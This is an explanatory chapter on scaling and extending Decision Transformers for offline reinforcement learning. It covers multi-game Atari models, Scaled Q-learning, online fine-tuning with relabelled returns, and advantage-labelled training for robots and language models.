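Relabelled returns, value functions and simulated trajectories all complicate a method whose main attraction was its simplicity. Language models improved mostly through larger networks and more text, while keeping the same training objective. A Decision Transformer learns in much the same way, so scale might help it too.

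### One network for 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network to play 41 Atari games. For each game, they used the complete learning histories of two DQN agents, about 100 million timesteps. Chen and colleagues had trained a separate network for each game on 500,000 timesteps. The largest multi-game model has 200 million weights, roughly a hundred times as many as each of theirs.

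The window, however, covers only four timesteps. The program cuts each screen image into 36 patches and gives each patch a token, so a timestep takes 39 tokens instead of three, and the window holds 156. Because each timestep has one image, the window contains no more images than a single stacked state in Chen and colleagues' model, so the benefits of scale here did not depend on a long memory.

Most of the data comes from agents that were still learning, so a model that merely imitated it would often play badly. Instead of setting a target return by hand, Lee and colleagues let the model infer one. They placed the return-to-go after the image in the sequence, so that the network could learn to predict it. At each timestep, the program reweights the predicted probability of every possible return R in the same way as the Elastic Decision Transformer:

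new probability ∝ P(R) × exp(10 × (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

The return tokens range from −20 to 100. If these are also the bounds in the formula, every 12 additional points of return multiply the weight by about 2.7.

| Return | Predicted probability | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 6% |
| 44 | 40% | 33% |
| 68 | 10% | 61% |

A return with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero, so the sampled request is high but plausible.

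The model's interquartile mean score over the games was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for its training data. It outscored a transformer trained by behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games, although networks trained on a single game still did better. Its performance rose steadily as it was scaled from 10 million to 200 million weights, while CQL gained nothing from a larger network. Larger Decision Transformers also adapted better to five new games after further training on 1% of those games' data.

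Lee and colleagues compared return conditioning with filtering, using models with 40 million weights. Behaviour cloning improved when they trained it on only the top 10% of trajectories, but the Decision Transformer, trained on all the data, did better still. On the walking robots, filtered cloning had been about as good as the Decision Transformer.

In several games, the model's three best rollouts also scored well above the best recorded episode. This is evidence that it can sometimes outperform its data, though not that it does so on average. Training took so long that the team ran only one seed per model.

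### Value-based learning at the same scale

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, attribute the CQL baseline's failure to scale to its image-processing network. These results had seemed to show that sequence modelling scales and value-based learning does not, but return-conditioned models with the same kind of network had also got worse as they grew.

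Scaled Q-learning, a version of CQL, uses a ResNet, a standard network for image recognition, and rescales its internal features to a fixed length. It also predicts a probability for each range of returns instead of a single average, and trains these predictions with cross-entropy. Switching to these predictions raised the median score over 40 games from 59.5% to 98.9% of human level with the largest network in that comparison.

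The team compared Scaled Q-learning with the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on two datasets. The scores are again interquartile means.

| Training data | Score of the data itself | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of each learning history, 400 million timesteps | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Complete histories, 2 billion timesteps | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

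On the complete histories, the methods scored about the same, although the Q-network was less than half the size of the transformer. The difference of 2.3 points means little with one seed each. This dataset was about half as large as the one Lee and colleagues used, which may be why the Decision Transformer scored below the 126% they reported.

On the early data, Scaled Q-learning scored two and a half times as high as the Decision Transformer. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues argue that good play there requires stitching, which is consistent with Scaled Q-learning's lead. But a perfect imitator would match the score of its training data without stitching, so a lack of stitching doesn't explain why the Decision Transformer scored below its own data. More poor-quality data did not make up for the absence of good trajectories.

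Scaled Q-learning also adapted better to new games, scoring 82% higher on average than the other pre-trained methods. Larger networks can therefore help both approaches, and the choice between them still depends on the data.

### Data before network size

For a single game, more data helps more than a bigger network. Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data gave the Decision Transformer 2.5 times the average score on the four Atari games that Chen and colleagues had used. The score rose reliably up to 1.5 million timesteps. With the same data, increasing the layers from 6 to as many as 64 did not improve the score and may have lowered it. Increasing both data and layers was slightly better than adding data alone.

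The average may again depend mostly on Breakout, so the factor of 2.5 is not a general rule. But putting more data ahead of a larger model agrees with the multi-game results, where larger networks helped once each game had about 100 million timesteps. The laboratory with the robot log should therefore collect more walks before it trains a larger model.

### Many tasks for one robot arm

In Atari, the screen shows which game the agent is playing, but a robot arm's state may look the same whether the task is to push a cup or open a drawer. Prompt-based Decision Transformers therefore put part of a successful trajectory from the current task before the usual context window.

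*DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how long this prompt should be on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Five timesteps were enough for a 100% success rate at reaching for a point. Pushing a coffee cup needed 30 timesteps for an 80% success rate, which rose to 100% when the program adjusted the prompt length during training. A longer prompt made the arm worse at reaching because it spread the model's attention over redundant tokens.

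The method learns a prompt length for each task. It also retrieves the recorded segment that most resembles the current situation at each decision, and uses a learned value function to correct the requested return. Together, these changes improved performance over HarmoDT, an earlier multi-task Decision Transformer, by 11.73% on near-optimal data and 13.34% on poorer data. The value function is meant to help with stitching, so training on more tasks evidently had not solved that problem.

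### Learning from its own episodes

Practice can supply trajectories that the original log lacks. The Online Decision Transformer from Zheng and colleagues first learns from recorded data, then repeats this cycle:

1. The model plays one episode with a target of twice the expert's return. It samples each action from a normal distribution, so that it tries different things.
2. The program replaces the requested returns in the new trajectory with those the model actually earned.
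3. The trajectory enters a buffer, which initially holds the best recorded trajectories, and the oldest one leaves.
4. The model trains on the buffer for 300 updates.

In the earlier rollout, the target was 8 and the rewards were 1, 0, 2 and 3. The model received returns-to-go of 8, 7, 7 and 5, but the buffer stores the returns it actually earned from each step onward, which are 6, 5, 5 and 3. This makes the trajectory a correct example of how to earn 6 instead of a false example of how to earn 8. Without this relabelling, the score on Hopper soon stopped improving.

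The other addition keeps the model from settling on one action too early. Entropy measures how spread out the action distribution is, and training must keep its average over the window above a minimum β:

loss = average of −log p(recorded action) − λ × entropy

The program raises λ when the entropy is below β and lowers it when the entropy is above. For continuous actions, entropy can be negative. An action in Hopper is three numbers between −1 and 1. One run there used β = −3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 if all three numbers have the same spread. Because the limit applies to the average entropy, the model can still act precisely at a critical moment if it varies its actions more at other times.

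Zheng and colleagues gave their model and IQL 200,000 timesteps of practice.

| Data | Online Decision Transformer, before | After | IQL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight walking datasets | 69.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| AntMaze, small | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| AntMaze, small, diverse data | 50.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 56.8 |

The Online Decision Transformer gained much more from practice in the environment than IQL did, but this mostly just brought it level with IQL. About 60% of the gain on the walking robots came from Hopper's medium data. Soft actor-critic, trained from scratch with the same amount of practice, did worse on every robot except HalfCheetah.

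Practice also made the target return matter less. Before practice, the model's return on Hopper rose with the target over a wide range. Afterwards, almost any target produced a similar return, except that very high ones made it slightly worse, so the model behaved much like an ordinary policy that has no target. By then the buffer contained mainly the model's own recent episodes, whose returns were probably similar.

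### When practice doesn't help

This cycle can improve the model only if some new episodes are better than the old ones. Yan and colleagues, whose bound shows how quickly the guarantee weakens for high targets, tested what happens when the initial data is poor. They also tried a repair, which adds the value of the model's action μ to the usual training on recorded actions a:

loss = ‖μ − a‖² − 0.1 × Q(s, μ)

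The second term moves the action in the direction that raises its estimated value. The estimates come from TD3, a value-based method that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. The table gives average scores after up to 500,000 timesteps of practice with four walking robots.

| Training during practice | Random data | Medium and medium-replay data | All 12 datasets |
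|---|---|---|---|
| Online Decision Transformer | 17.6 | 73.9 | 55.1 |
| Online Decision Transformer with TD3 term | 66.3 | 99.4 | 88.4 |
| Same transformer, TD3 term only | 69.4 | 96.8 | 87.6 |
| IQL | 22.8 | 72.5 | 55.9 |

The Online Decision Transformer made hardly any progress on HalfCheetah and got worse on Ant when it started from random play. Gradually raising the target return did not solve the problem, but adding a TD3 term nearly quadrupled the average score on random data.

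On these robots, the TD3 term alone worked about as well as the combined loss, so the supervised term added little during practice. It helped more on harder tasks. In the small and medium AntMaze tasks, the combined loss did much better than TD3 alone. On tasks with a simulated hand, TD3 alone often failed during practice because it could not recover from a poor policy. Continued training on recorded actions seems to protect the model from this.

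The choice of value-based method also matters. DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3, solved the one-state problem in which the Online Decision Transformer missed the best action. But on the walking robots, adding DDPG to the Online Decision Transformer cut its average return to less than half of what it was without DDPG.

### Robots that learn from labelled actions

Some recent robot models replace the return-to-go with a simpler label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements for the robot's arms. Its training method, Recap, has four steps:

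1. Robots attempt a task. People mark each episode as a success or failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many timesteps remain until success. It learns directly from the recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each action and adds the text "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds a threshold, or "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label.
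4. The robot model trains on all the actions, with the label as an additional input. At run time, it receives the positive label.

The advantage compares the robot's progress with what the second network predicted:

advantage = rewards over the next N timesteps + value afterwards − value now

Each timestep has a reward of −1, so a prediction of 100 timesteps to success gives a value of −100. If ten timesteps later the prediction is 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot made 20 timesteps of progress in 10. If the new prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5.

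Recap more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains are relative to a model trained on demonstrations of the same task but without practice on the robot. In a test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised the success rate to 97% without any human corrections.

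Amin and colleagues also trained the robot with two other methods, using the data Recap had collected. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates better actions more strongly, succeeded reasonably often but produced slower movements. PPO needed tight limits on each update to remain stable, and also performed well below Recap. The comparison with advantage-weighted regression supports the original argument for conditioning over filtering, which is that a model can learn from poor actions if a label identifies them.

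Like the Decision Transformer, Recap uses supervised training on good and bad behaviour, and the model is conditioned on good behaviour at run time. Recap doesn't set a numerical target or subtract rewards from it. It needs a value function to calculate advantages, as ACT does.

The two-valued label also reduces gambling. In the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a rare 10, a threshold of 0 labels every safe action positive but only a tenth of the risky ones. Asking for "positive" therefore selects the safe action 91% of the time and earns about 4.6 on average, compared with 1 when asking for a return of 10. This protection would disappear if the threshold were above 2, the safe action's advantage, because only winning gambles would then be labelled positive.

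### Quality labels in robots and language models

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains Physical Intelligence's next major model on demonstrations, failed attempts and the behaviour of earlier models, including some that had practised with reinforcement learning. The labels for each whole episode give its length, rounded to the nearest 500 timesteps, and a human rating of its quality from 1 to 5. People also mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time, the prompt specifies a fast, high-quality episode without mistakes.

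The length label is close to a return, because with a reward of −1 per timestep, as in Recap, a successful episode's return is minus its length. But the label doesn't count down as the episode proceeds, so it resembles the fixed target that Kumar, Peng and Levine used in 2019 more than a return-to-go. Creating these labels requires people to rate the episodes, but it doesn't require a value function. The model also compresses the camera history into a fixed number of tokens, so a longer history doesn't lengthen the input to its main network.

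Ai and colleagues report that the model matches more specialised robots trained with reinforcement learning at tasks such as making espresso. The model learned partly from the behaviour of such robots, so this result doesn't show that quality labels can replace reinforcement learning. Since October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models to outside developers, who can adapt them to their own robots.

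Other teams are developing the same idea. According to *ALIGN* (2026), a robot model called χ0 estimates which of two moments shows more progress within a stage of the task, then also reduces the result to a two-valued label. There is little independent evidence on which design works best. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with an open-source reproduction of Recap's advantage conditioning. The reproduction learned mostly from ordinary attempts, while RePO-VLA learned from slips and displacements that its developers deliberately caused. The paper concludes that neither result shows one method to be better.

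In language models, the label can be a single token. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored each sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" token before it. After training, they began each generation with the "good" token. This reduced unwanted output, such as toxic language and personal information, by up to a factor of ten, and the model kept its general abilities. Like Decision Transformer, the method learns from bad examples but asks for good ones. It doesn't use a return-to-go, because each score covers only the sentence after the token and there is no later reward to assign to earlier choices.
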